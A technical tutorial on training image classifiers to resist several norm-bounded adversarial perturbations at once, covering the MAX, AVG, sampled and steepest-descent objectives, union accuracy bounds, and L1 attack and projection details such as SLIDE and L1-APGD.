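# Training image classifiers against several perturbation types: worst-case, averaged, sampled and steepest-descent objectives

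## What it means to train one classifier against several kinds of perturbation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. For an image classifier, the alteration is a change to the pixel values, often too faint for a person to notice. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an ordinary small convolutional network to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A one-step attack that changed each pixel's value by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), cut the accuracy to 6.4%.

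The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack has altered. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, still count it among the most effective methods for making networks robust. But it protects mainly against the kind of alteration used in training. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour images in ten classes) against faint changes to the whole image. The network classified 50.7% of test images correctly under attacks of that kind, but 16.0% under attacks that may concentrate the change in a few pixels.

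An attacker can use either type of perturbation. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one type, may be robust to neither. Researchers have therefore tried to train one network against several types together. The proposed objectives differ in which altered images the network trains on and how much weight each image gets.

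### Three norms and their radii

A perturbation is a list of changes, one for each pixel value. An MNIST image has 784 such values and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, because each of its 32 × 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value. A norm measures the perturbation's size as a single number. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change in the list, the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Here, a perturbation type is the set of all perturbations whose norm is at most a fixed radius ε. The set forms a ball around the original image, though only the L2 ball is round.

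| Norm | Usual radius, MNIST | Usual radius, CIFAR-10 | A change that uses up the CIFAR-10 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.3 | 8/255, or 0.03 | all 3,072 values move by 8 of the 255 brightness steps |
| L2 | 2 | 0.5 | 100 values move by 0.05 each |
| L1 | 10 | 12 | 12 values jump from 0 to 1 |

The first change is faint and covers the whole image, the second is moderate and covers part of it, and the third is a handful of strong specks. *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (Cevher, 2023), a set of lecture slides, shows a hard-to-see L-infinity attack next to an obvious L1 attack. A change can therefore be small in a norm and still be visible. The norms only roughly approximate the set of changes that should not alter the classifier's answer.

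At these radii no ball contains another, so the problem can't be reduced to training against the largest. The L-infinity change in the table has an L1 norm of about 96 and an L2 norm of about 1.7, which puts it far outside the other two balls. The twelve specks have an L-infinity norm of 1, more than thirty times the L-infinity radius. The L1 and L-infinity balls together don't cover the L2 ball either. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, calculated that on CIFAR-10 some perturbations with an L2 norm of only about 0.22 lie outside both, so an L2 ball of radius 0.5 contains many perturbations that are in neither.

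These radii are conventions, and some papers use others. Tramèr and Boneh used 4/255 for L-infinity and 2000/255 (about 7.8) for L1 on CIFAR-10, both easier than the values in the table. *S2O* (2026) reports results at two settings, one with an L-infinity radius of 2/255 and the other with an L2 radius of 1.5. Even 0.03 and 8/255 differ slightly. A robust accuracy means little without its radii, and methods can't be ranked by accuracies measured at different radii.

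### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the loss (a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse) small on the training images. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that problem. For images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, a network $f_\theta$, a loss $\ell$ and a set $\Delta$ of allowed perturbations, adversarial training aims at

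$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big).$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss for one image and fixed weights. The outer minimisation is the training. In practice, the two alternate for each batch of images. The attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated steps that raise the loss and projects the result back into the ball after each step. The weights are then updated on the attacked images as in ordinary training.

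To cover several norms, Maini and colleagues keep the formula but let $\Delta$ be the union of the L1, L2 and L-infinity balls, so a perturbation is allowed if it lies in at least one of them. The highest loss over the union is the largest of the three balls' highest losses. But the union is awkward to search directly because it isn't convex. For example, the point halfway between the twelve specks and the faint all-over change lies in none of the three balls.

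The outer step needs the gradient of a maximum with respect to θ, and the maximising perturbation itself moves when θ moves. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s, removes this difficulty under certain conditions. Write $g(\theta,\delta)$ for the loss on one image with perturbation δ, and $\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta} g(\theta,\delta)$ for the worst-case loss. Suppose that $\Delta$ is compact (closed and bounded, which a union of three balls is), and that $g$ is differentiable in θ with a continuous gradient. Then the slope of φ in a direction $h$ is

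$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta^*} \; h^\top \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^*),$$

where $\delta^*$ ranges over all perturbations that attain the maximum. If there is only one, then $\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^*)$. One may find the worst perturbation, treat it as a constant, and differentiate the loss at that point as if no maximisation had taken place. This is exactly what adversarial training does.

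The theorem's conditions hold only approximately for neural networks. The most serious gap is that PGD doesn't find the true maximum. The loss has many local peaks, and the attack stops on one of them after a fixed number of steps. Maini and colleagues say the theorem "does not strictly apply" for this reason, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds that a badly suboptimal attack can make the weight update misleading. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images per dataset and found many distinct peaks with nearly equal losses, which suggests that any of them is good enough. But they tested only L-infinity, and the result may not hold for L1, where Tramèr and Boneh found the textbook form of PGD very inefficient.

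A smaller gap is that common network components, such as rectified linear units (which replace negative values with zero), have kinks where no gradient exists. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on one.

When several perturbations tie for the highest loss, a step against the gradient at one of them can raise the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed this with a counterexample to the claim by Mądry and colleagues that such a step lowers it. Cevher, a co-author of the paper, gives a one-line version, with $\phi(x)=\max_{\delta\in[-1,1]} x\delta=|x|$ at $x=0$. Every $\delta$ between −1 and 1 attains the maximum there. If we pick $\delta=1$, the gradient with respect to $x$ is 1, so the update moves $x$ below zero and $|x|$ increases. The original argument showed that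 a step along the gradient raises the worst-case loss and concluded that the opposite step lowers it. That doesn't follow, because a different maximiser may give the highest loss after the opposite step.

Suppose that the L1 and L-infinity attacks on an image tie for the highest loss, with weight gradients $g_1$ and $g_\infty$. A small step along $-g_1$ lowers the loss on the L1 version and changes the loss on the L-infinity version in proportion to $-g_1^\top g_\infty$. If $g_1^\top g_\infty$ is negative, the L-infinity loss increases, and so the worst-case loss rises.

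It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Latorre and colleagues built a training method that computes a genuine descent direction from several maximisers, and it improved robustness on CIFAR-10 faster early in training. But ordinary PGD training did better on networks that combine rectified linear units with batch normalisation, a common rescaling layer, and they knew of no theory that explains why. Danskin's theorem is best treated as a motivation for adversarial training, while the evidence that such training works comes from experiments.

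### Per-norm, average and union accuracy

Per-norm accuracy is the share of test images the network classifies correctly under attacks of one norm. A network trained against three norms has three such numbers, and there are two common ways to combine them. Average accuracy is their mean. Union accuracy is the share of test images the network classifies correctly under every attack of every norm considered. Tramèr and Boneh regard union accuracy as the more natural measure for security, since a real attacker picks whichever perturbation works on each image.

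All these figures come from particular attacks, which can miss adversarial examples, so they are upper limits on the true values. They are sometimes far too high, for example when a network's gradients no longer lead an attack to adversarial examples that still exist. This failure is known as gradient masking.

The per-norm accuracies do not determine the union accuracy, but they confine it. An image is lost to the union if it is lost under at least one norm. The lost images therefore number at least as many as under the worst single norm, and at most the sum over all norms, which they reach when no image is lost twice. With $a_p$ for the accuracy under norm $p$,

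$$\max\Big(0,\; 1-\sum_p (1-a_p)\Big)\;\le\; a_{\text{union}}\;\le\; \min_p a_p .$$

Suppose a network misclassifies four of ten test images under L-infinity perturbations, three under L1 and two under L2. Its per-norm accuracies are 60%, 70% and 80%, and its average accuracy is 70%. Its union accuracy depends on how much the three sets of misclassified images overlap.

| Lost under L-infinity | Lost under L1 | Lost under L2 | Lost to the union | Union accuracy |
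|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 4 images | 60% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 6 | 6 images | 40% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7 | 8, 9 | 9 images | 10% |

Trained networks tend to resemble the first row. One of Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 networks had an accuracy of 65.7% under L-infinity and 62.5% under L1, so its union accuracy could be anywhere from 28.2% to 62.5%. They measured 61.1%, close to the upper bound. They concluded that most images survive both kinds of attack or neither, and that some images are easier to classify robustly than others. With three norms and errors near one half under each, which is common on CIFAR-10, the lower bound is zero and only the upper bound is useful.

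The average can hide low accuracy under one perturbation type. Croce and Hein tested a network trained only against L-infinity and measured accuracies of 48.1% under L-infinity, 59.8% under L2 and 7.7% under L1. The average is 38.5%, but the union accuracy is 7.7%.

Current papers mostly use the term in this sense. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), for instance, defines union accuracy as the fraction of samples that stay correctly classified under all three norms. In *Generalist++* (2025), however, the figure labelled "Union" is the mean of the L-infinity and L2 accuracies, which is an average accuracy by the definitions above and generally higher than union accuracy.

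### Four ways to train

Four schemes turn the problem into a training procedure.

- MAX: attack each image once per norm and train only on the version with the highest loss.
- AVG: attack each image once per norm and train on all the versions, averaging their losses.
- SAT, or stochastic adversarial training: draw one norm at random for each batch and run only that attack.
- MSD, or multi steepest descent: run a single attack that tries a step in every norm at each iteration and keeps the one with the highest loss.

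MAX and AVG come from Tramèr and Boneh, who derived them from the union and the average error respectively. Maini and colleagues proposed MSD, which also targets the union. Croce and Hein credit SAT to Madaan and colleagues (2021). These approaches are still in use. *Robust CurveMoE* uses MSD as a baseline, and the training algorithm in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), a study of a newer optimiser, samples one norm per batch.

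### Why robustness to one norm can cost robustness to another

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data no training method can come close to the best achievable accuracy under two norms at once, because the features that withstand perturbations in one norm are the ones that fail under the other.

The example is a classification task with two equally likely labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input has one strong feature $x_0$, which equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ (at least one half) and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features $x_1,\dots,x_d$, each random with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1. Here $\eta=\alpha/\sqrt d$ for a constant $\alpha$, so one weak feature carries almost no information about $y$ when $d$ is large.

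If $d=10{,}000$ and $\alpha=3$, then η is 0.03. The sum of the weak features is about +300 or −300 depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label about 99.9% of the time. An L-infinity perturbation of 0.06 can shift the sum by 600, which makes one label look like the other, but it changes $x_0$ by at most 0.06. An L1 perturbation of 2 can change $x_0$ from +1 to −1, but it can shift the sum by only 2. A classifier that relies on $x_0$ therefore withstands the L-infinity attack and fails under the L1 attack, and the reverse is true of one that relies on the weak features.

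No mixture of the features resists both kinds of perturbation. Theorem 1 in Tramèr and Boneh shows that, for L-infinity perturbations of radius 2η and L1 perturbations of radius 2, every classifier has an average error of at least one half, which is no better than always predicting the same class.

The proof needs only two perturbations. The first, $r_\infty$, shifts every weak feature by $-2y\eta$ and leaves $x_0$ alone. The second, $r_1$, changes $x_0$ to $-x_0$ and leaves the weak features alone. Write (+,−) for an input whose strong feature is distributed as for label +1 and whose weak features are distributed as for label −1, and (−,+) for the reverse. Then $r_\infty$ produces (+,−) when the label is +1 and (−,+) when it is −1. $r_1$ produces the same two kinds of input with the labels exchanged, (−,+) for label +1 and (+,−) for label −1.

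Let $p_{+-}$ be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on a (+,−) input, and $p_{-+}$ the probability that it answers +1 on a (−,+) input. Since the labels are equally likely,

$$\text{accuracy under } r_\infty=\tfrac12\,(1+p_{+-}-p_{-+}),\qquad \text{accuracy under } r_1=\tfrac12\,(1+p_{-+}-p_{+-}).$$

Any classifier's accuracies under $r_\infty$ and $r_1$ add up to exactly 1. Because these are only two of the allowed perturbations, the accuracies under the worst perturbation of each type add up to at most 1. The average accuracy is therefore at most one half, and so is the union accuracy, which never exceeds the average.

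The example also shows why the choice of objective matters when features conflict. With $p_0=0.95$, a classifier that uses only $x_0$ has 95% accuracy under $r_\infty$ and 5% under $r_1$, while a classifier that always answers +1 has 50% under each. Both classifiers are poor, and both average 50% over the two perturbations. Their worst-case, or union, accuracies differ. The first classifier has 0% because it never gets the same input right under both perturbations, while the constant one has 50%.

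This result is for a distribution constructed for the purpose and proves nothing about natural images. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such distributions are much simpler than real data and need not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They conjecture only that current networks rely on superficial image statistics that share some properties with the toy features. The result also depends on the radii, and they describe other settings of the toy model in which a nonlinear classifier can resist both norms. The argument extends to other pairs of dual norms besides L1 and L-infinity. It doesn't cover L2, which is its own dual, and in Croce and Hein's experiments training against either L1 or L-infinity also gave partial robustness to L2.

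The perturbation types seem to conflict less on real images than in the construction. The two accuracies of the CIFAR-10 network above, 65.7% and 62.5%, add up to 128%, whereas the theorem would cap the sum at 100%. Some conflict remains, since that network did somewhat worse under each norm than a network trained against that norm alone.

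## Building the attack for each norm

All four schemes, including MSD with its combined attack, use the same steps and projections for each norm.

Each PGD iteration starts from the current perturbation δ. The attack computes the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the pixel values, adds a step $v$ to δ that should raise the loss, and projects the sum back into the ball. Only the step and the projection depend on the norm. Each is a one-line formula for L-infinity and L2, but L1 needs more care.

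### The steepest step

The raw gradient makes a poor step. Maini and colleagues note that at the original images it is typically too small for efficient progress. PGD attacks therefore fix the length α of the step in advance and use the gradient only to choose its direction. A small step changes the loss by about $v^\top g$, so the best step of length α is

$$v=\arg\max_{\|v\|_p\le\alpha} v^\top g .$$

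This is the steepest descent step. The name comes from minimisation, although the attack goes uphill.

Under the L-infinity norm, the limit applies to each coordinate separately, so the sum $\sum_i v_i g_i$ is largest when each term is as large as possible. This gives $v_i=\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. Under the L2 norm, $v^\top g$ is at most $\|v\|_2\|g\|_2$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality only when $v$ points along $g$, so the step is $\alpha g/\|g\|_2$. Under the L1 norm, α limits the total change across all coordinates. Changing coordinate $i$ by one unit in the direction of $\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$ raises the loss by $|g_i|$, so the step changes only the coordinate with the largest $|g_i|$, by $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$.

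For the gradient $(0.6, -0.3, 0.1, 0.05)$ and α = 1, the three steps are:

| Norm | Step | Predicted rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (1, −1, 1, 1) | 1.05 |
| L2 | (0.88, −0.44, 0.15, 0.07) | 0.68 |
| L1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.60 |

The L-infinity step moves the last coordinate as far as the first, although the gradient there is twelve times smaller, while the L1 step changes only the first coordinate. The last column can't be used to rank the attacks, because a step of length 1 is very large in L-infinity and ordinary in L1. On CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues used step sizes of 0.003 for L-infinity, 0.05 for L2 and 1.0 for L1.

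### The projection

The projection of δ is the point in the ball nearest to δ in Euclidean distance. For L-infinity, the attack clips each entry of δ to the interval [−ε, ε]. For L2, it multiplies δ by $\epsilon/\|\delta\|_2$ if the L2 norm of δ exceeds ε.

Rescaling would also bring a perturbation into the L1 ball, but not at the nearest point. To reach that, one subtracts the same threshold η from every magnitude, sets to zero whatever would become negative, and keeps the signs:

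$$z_i=\mathrm{sign}(\delta_i)\,\max(|\delta_i|-\eta,\,0).$$

The entries that stay nonzero are all cut by the same amount. This is because reducing any of them by a given amount lowers the L1 norm equally, but adds more to the squared distance if that entry has already been cut more.

The threshold has to make the remaining magnitudes add up to ε. To find it, sort the magnitudes into $\gamma_1\ge\gamma_2\ge\dots\ge\gamma_n$. If exactly the $j$ largest survive, the threshold must be

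$$\eta_j=\frac1j\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{j}\gamma_r-\epsilon\Big).$$

The right $j$ is the largest one for which $\gamma_j>\eta_j$.

Take the perturbation (0.9, 0.5, −0.1) and radius 1. Its L1 norm is 1.5, so it lies outside the ball.

- For $j=1$, the threshold is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and 0.9 is above it.
- For $j=2$, it is (1.4 − 1)/2 = 0.2, and 0.5 is above it.
- For $j=3$, it is (1.5 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.17, and 0.1 is below it.

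With η = 0.2, two entries remain nonzero and the projection is (0.7, 0.3, 0), which is 0.30 from the starting point. Rescaling would give (0.6, 0.33, −0.07), which is 0.34 away and has no zeros.

The version of this routine in the appendix of Maini and colleagues needs one correction. It computes $\mathrm{sign}(\delta_i)\max(\gamma_i-\eta,0)$, which subtracts the threshold from the $i$-th largest magnitude instead of the magnitude of the $i$-th entry. The error doesn't affect the example above because its entries are already in descending order. For (−0.1, 0.9, 0.5), the printed line gives (−0.7, 0.3, 0) instead of the correct (0, 0.7, 0.3).

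The code also needs a check, missing from the printed algorithm, that leaves perturbations already inside the ball unchanged. Without it, η is negative for these perturbations and the routine pushes them outwards. With radius 1, for instance, (0.3, 0.1) would become (0.6, 0.4).

### Keeping the pixels between 0 and 1

Every pixel value in the attacked image must stay between 0 and 1. For L-infinity, clipping to this range after the projection is harmless, because both limits apply to each value separately. For L1, Tramèr and Boneh, as well as Maini and colleagues, also projected first and clipped afterwards. Croce and Hein (2021) proved in *Mind the Box* that this order can leave the result too close to the original image, so the attack misses part of the allowed set.

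A two-pixel example shows how clipping after projection can leave part of the radius unused. The image is (0.8, 0.2), the radius is 1 and the perturbation before projection is (1.0, 0.9). Projecting onto the ball gives (0.55, 0.45). The first pixel can rise by only 0.2 before reaching its maximum of 1, so clipping reduces the perturbation to (0.2, 0.45) and leaves 0.35 of the radius unused. The nearest perturbation that satisfies both constraints is (0.2, 0.8), which uses the full radius.

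The exact projection needs only a small change to the formula. Let $r_i$ be the distance that pixel value $i$ can move in the direction of $\delta_i$ before it reaches 0 or 1. Then

$$z_i=\mathrm{sign}(\delta_i)\,\min\big(\max(|\delta_i|-\lambda,0),\,r_i\big),$$

where λ is zero if the resulting magnitudes already add up to at most ε, and otherwise takes the value that makes them add up to exactly ε. For $d$ pixel values the computation takes time proportional to $d\log d$, like the plain L1 projection. In the tests by Croce and Hein, the exact version strengthened nearly every attack, including the two older ones, though it helped those only slightly.

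### Why the pure L1 step is too weak

The pure L1 step changes one pixel value per iteration, so a ten-iteration training attack can alter at most ten of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Each value can move by at most 1, so the total change is at most 10, and the attack never reaches the usual radius of 12. More iterations would help, but they would slow training because the attack runs on every image in every batch.

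The attack can also get stuck. Suppose the largest gradient is positive and belongs to a pixel that is already at 1. The step pushes the pixel past 1, clipping returns it to 1, and the next iteration computes the same gradient and repeats the step.

Tramèr and Boneh addressed both problems with an attack called SLIDE, for sparse L1 descent. At each iteration it does the following:

1. Compute the gradient and ignore pixel values at 0 or 1 whose gradient points out of range.
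2. Keep the coordinates whose gradient magnitude is at or above a chosen percentile $q$.
3. Replace them with their signs and divide by their number, so that the step has L1 norm 1.
4. Multiply by the step size, add the result to the perturbation and project onto the L1 ball.

With $q$ at the 99th percentile, a CIFAR-10 step changes about 31 values. For the four-coordinate gradient above, keeping the top two gives the step (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) and a predicted rise of 0.45, less than the 0.60 of the pure step. This smaller rise is the trade-off for changing many values at once. In attacks of up to 1,000 steps on undefended networks, SLIDE raised the loss far more than the pure step did when $q$ was well chosen. It was also competitive with EAD, a slower attack based on general optimisation.

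When Tramèr and Boneh trained with a constant $q$, the network overfitted to the attack and did not become robust more generally. They therefore drew $q$ at random between 80% and 99.5% for each attack, so a step on a CIFAR-10 image changes between about 15 and 614 values.

Maini and colleagues randomised the number of coordinates directly, drawing an integer $k$ from 5 to 20 and moving each of the top $k$ coordinates by $\alpha/k$. Like SLIDE, their attack skips coordinates that would leave the pixel range. They report that the randomness helped to reduce gradient masking. Both groups found that training on L1 perturbations benefits from varying how many coordinates a step changes, though they chose quite different ranges.

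These repairs began as heuristics, which Croce and Hein later partly justified. The one-coordinate step is steepest only if pixel values are unbounded. When the maximisation includes the pixel range, the best step moves the coordinate with the largest gradient as far as the range allows, then the next largest, and so on until the L1 budget runs out.

Suppose the image is (0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2), the gradient is again (0.6, −0.3, 0.1, 0.05), and the budget is 1. The first value can rise by only 0.3 and the second can fall by 0.6, which leaves 0.1 for the third. The step is (0.3, −0.6, 0.1, 0), with a predicted rise in loss of 0.37. The pure L1 step, clipped to the pixel range, is (0.3, 0, 0, 0), with a predicted rise of only 0.18.

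Croce and Hein calculated that, for images with uniformly random pixel values, the true steepest step changes more than 2ε values on average over a reasonable range of radii, or more than 24 at the CIFAR-10 radius of 12. The best number of values to change varies with the image and the gradient, which is an argument against using any fixed percentile.

### L1-APGD

Auto-PGD (APGD) is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size during the attack. The L1 version from *Mind the Box* also adjusts how many values each step changes. It uses the exact projection and keeps the perturbation with the highest loss so far.

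The attack starts with dense steps that change 20% of all pixel values, and a step size equal to the radius. At regular checkpoints, once every 4% of the planned iterations, it updates both settings:

- **Number of values to change.** The attack counts the non-zero entries of the best perturbation so far and divides by 1.5. Steps therefore become sparser as the best perturbation does.
- **Step size.** If the number of values to change has fallen by more than 5% since the last checkpoint, the step size returns to its maximum and the search resumes from the best perturbation. Otherwise the step size shrinks by a factor of 1.5, down to a minimum of a tenth of the radius.

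In a ten-step training attack, there is a checkpoint at every iteration. Towards the end of longer attacks, steps change about 2ε values on average, consistent with the calculation, although the algorithm does not enforce that number.

A variant used for evaluation runs the first 30% of its iterations in a ball of three times the true radius, the next 30% at twice the radius and the rest at the true radius, projecting onto the new ball at each change. It starts with larger balls because the strongest perturbations tend to lie on low-dimensional faces of the allowed set, which an attack confined to that set may take many iterations to find. The same points lie in the interior of the larger balls.

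Croce and Hein compared the attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at radius 12, with 100 iterations each. The MSD network from Maini and colleagues classified 53.2% correctly under SLIDE and 49.7% under the multi-radius L1-APGD. For one of the networks trained only against L2, the figures were 32.3% and 27.1%. With 25 iterations, the single-radius version was stronger than the older attacks with 100 on the two networks used for that comparison.

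The one exception was a network already known for misleading gradients. It kept 41.4% accuracy under L1-APGD and 33.3% under SLIDE, but only 20.2% under an attack that uses no gradients, so a better gradient attack doesn't solve gradient masking.

The attack also made it practical to train against L1 alone. Croce and Hein used ten steps per image, starting from 5% of the pixel values instead of 20%, and their network kept 59.7% accuracy under the worst of five other L1 attacks. Maini and colleagues had reached 7.9% by training with their own L1 attack, even though it used a random number of coordinates.

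| L1 attack | Values changed per step on CIFAR-10 (3,072 in all) |
|---|---|
| Pure steepest step | 1 |
| Maini and colleagues | 5 to 20, at random |
| SLIDE as used in training | about 15 to 614, at random |
| L1-APGD as used in training | about 154 at first, then adaptive |

Current work largely keeps this design. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* uses APGD as the inner attack for all three norms, with ten iterations on CIFAR-10. Its L1 step moves the coordinates with the largest gradients and then projects. L1-APGD is the sensible default for a new implementation because it doesn't require tuning the step size or percentile for each network.

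### Step sizes, iterations, restarts and starting points

An attack with fixed steps has four settings to choose. The table lists published values for training. Where it gives no step size, either the attack sets its own or the source gives only the number of iterations. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Its settings and those in the row above it come from *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models* (Croce and Hein, 2022).

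| Source and dataset | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues, MNIST | 50 steps of 0.01 | 100 steps of 0.1 | 50 steps of 0.8 |
| Maini and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 40 steps of 0.003 | 50 steps of 0.05 | 50 steps of 1.0 |
| Tramèr and Boneh, MNIST | 40 steps | 100 steps | 100 steps |
| Tramèr and Boneh, CIFAR-10 | 10 steps | not trained | 20 steps |
| Croce and Hein, CIFAR-10, for AVG, MAX and MSD | 10 steps of ε/4 | 10 steps of ε/3 | 10 steps of SLIDE |
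| Croce and Hein, ImageNet | 5 steps of APGD | 5 steps of APGD | 15 steps of APGD |

An attack that starts from the unperturbed image can't reach the edge of its ball if the step size times the number of iterations is smaller than the radius. For the fixed step sizes in the table, this product is between 1.7 and 5 times the radius, which leaves room for the attack to change direction.

L1 attacks tend to need the most iterations. Tramèr and Boneh found that ten were too few for a strong L1 attack on CIFAR-10, so they used 20. When Croce and Hein trained on ImageNet, an epoch (one pass through the training images) took about 20 hours with the 15-step L1 attack, compared with about 6 hours with the five-step attacks in the other norms.

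A restart runs the attack again from another starting point and keeps the stronger result, so two runs take twice as much computation as one. On MNIST, Maini and colleagues ran the L1 attack twice by default, once from the unperturbed image and once from a random point in the ball. SLIDE starts from the unperturbed image. Tramèr and Boneh used a third of the full radius for the MNIST attacks during the first epoch to speed up convergence.

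Evaluation requires stronger attack settings than training. Maini and colleagues raised the number of attack iterations on CIFAR-10 to 100 for L-infinity, 500 for L2 and 100 for L1, and ran nearly all their attacks with ten restarts. They found that using up to ten restarts lowered the measured accuracy of their networks by 5 to 10%.

Objectives are also harder to compare when they are trained with different attacks. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Croce and Hein trained SAT with APGD, but trained AVG, MAX and MSD with ordinary PGD and SLIDE. A difference in robustness between SAT and the other three may therefore come partly from the attack.

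## Training on the strongest attack or on all of them

MAX and AVG both run one attack per norm on every training image. MAX then trains on the attacked version with the highest loss, while AVG trains on all the attacked versions.

### The objectives and the procedure for one batch

Write $L_{i,p}(\theta)$ for the highest loss on image $x_i$ within the ball of norm $p$:

$$L_{i,p}(\theta)=\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon_p}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

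For $m$ images and three norms, training minimises one of these two quantities over θ:

$$\mathrm{MAX}(\theta)=\frac1m\sum_i\max_p L_{i,p}(\theta),\qquad \mathrm{AVG}(\theta)=\frac1m\sum_i\frac13\sum_p L_{i,p}(\theta).$$

MAX is the worst-case loss over the union of the three balls. Training approximates it by running PGD in each ball, and PGD may fall further short of the true maximum in one norm than in another. Suppose the true maximum loss for an image is 2.3 in the L1 ball and 2.0 in the L-infinity ball, but the L1 attack reaches only 0.5. MAX then trains the network on the L-infinity version and omits the more harmful L1 perturbation. AVG uses the same weak attack, but it includes an L1 version of the image in every update.

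For each batch, the procedure is:

1. Hold the network's weights fixed and run the attack for each norm on every image.
2. Compute the loss of every attacked version.
3. Under MAX, keep only the version with the highest loss for each image. Under AVG, keep all of them.
4. Average the losses of the versions kept, and compute the gradient with respect to the weights, treating the perturbations as constants.
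5. Update the weights.

The choice in step 3 is separate for each image, so a MAX batch can contain perturbations of all three norms. An AVG batch is three times as large as the original. Tramèr and Boneh ran out of graphics memory with only two perturbation types on CIFAR-10, so they halved the number of images per AVG batch and doubled the number of training steps to compensate.

If $\delta_{i,p}$ is the perturbation found for image $i$ in norm $p$, and $p_i$ is the norm with the highest loss for that image, the two gradients are

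$$g_{\mathrm{MAX}}=\frac1m\sum_i\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_{i,p_i}),y_i\big),\qquad g_{\mathrm{AVG}}=\frac1{3m}\sum_i\sum_p\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_{i,p}),y_i\big).$$

The MAX gradient contains one attack per image and the AVG gradient contains all of them.

### A worked example

Take a batch of two images, a cat and a ship, with these losses:

| Image | L-infinity attack | L2 attack | L1 attack | Highest | Mean |
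|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.10 |
| Ship | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.87 |

The MAX objective is the mean of 2.0 and 1.0, which is 1.5. The AVG objective is the mean of all six losses, about 0.98.

Suppose an update cuts the cat's L-infinity loss by 0.4, raises its other two losses by 0.3 each and leaves the ship's losses unchanged. The cat's losses become 1.6, 1.1 and 0.8. The MAX objective falls by 0.2, to 1.3, while the AVG objective rises by about 0.03, to 1.02.

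MAX does not penalize a rise in the cat's other losses until one of them becomes the highest. If the same update happened again, the losses would be 1.2, 1.4 and 1.1. The next MAX update would then train on the L2 version, which would be the strongest. MAX therefore corrects itself, but it can use updates to reverse increases in loss that earlier updates caused.

Neither objective measures accuracy directly. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a loss of $L$ means the network gives the correct class a probability of $e^{-L}$. The update raises that probability from 14% to 20% for the cat's L-infinity version, which the network probably still misclassifies. For the L1 version, the probability falls from 61%, which guarantees a correct classification, to 45%, which doesn't. The MAX objective has improved, but the union accuracy probably hasn't, and the L1 accuracy may have fallen.

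AVG also gives more weight to stronger attacks. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct class's score has magnitude $1-e^{-L}$, which increases with the loss $L$. For the cat before the update, this magnitude is 0.86 for the L-infinity version and 0.55 and 0.39 for the other two. The L-infinity version therefore accounts for nearly half of the total under AVG, compared with all of it under MAX.

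### The case for each

MAX models an attacker who can try every norm and use whichever works. Lowering AVG doesn't necessarily help against such an attacker, because two networks with the same average loss can have different highest losses. The cat's losses of 2.0, 0.8 and 0.5 have a mean of 1.1, as do three losses of 1.1, but the highest loss is 2.0 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. AVG does give some protection, since the highest of three non-negative losses is at most three times their mean, but this bound is loose unless the mean is close to zero.

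AVG matches an attacker who picks a norm at random. Xiao, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis*, call this a mixture attack. A real attacker seems to have little reason to choose this way, so the stronger arguments for AVG concern training itself. Both schemes have to run all three attacks, but AVG uses all three results while MAX discards two of them.

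The choice of attack under MAX is also arbitrary when losses are close. The ship's losses are 0.9 and 1.0, and a different random starting point for the L-infinity attack could reverse their order. The MAX update would then use a different perturbation and might point in quite a different direction, while the AVG gradient would hardly change.

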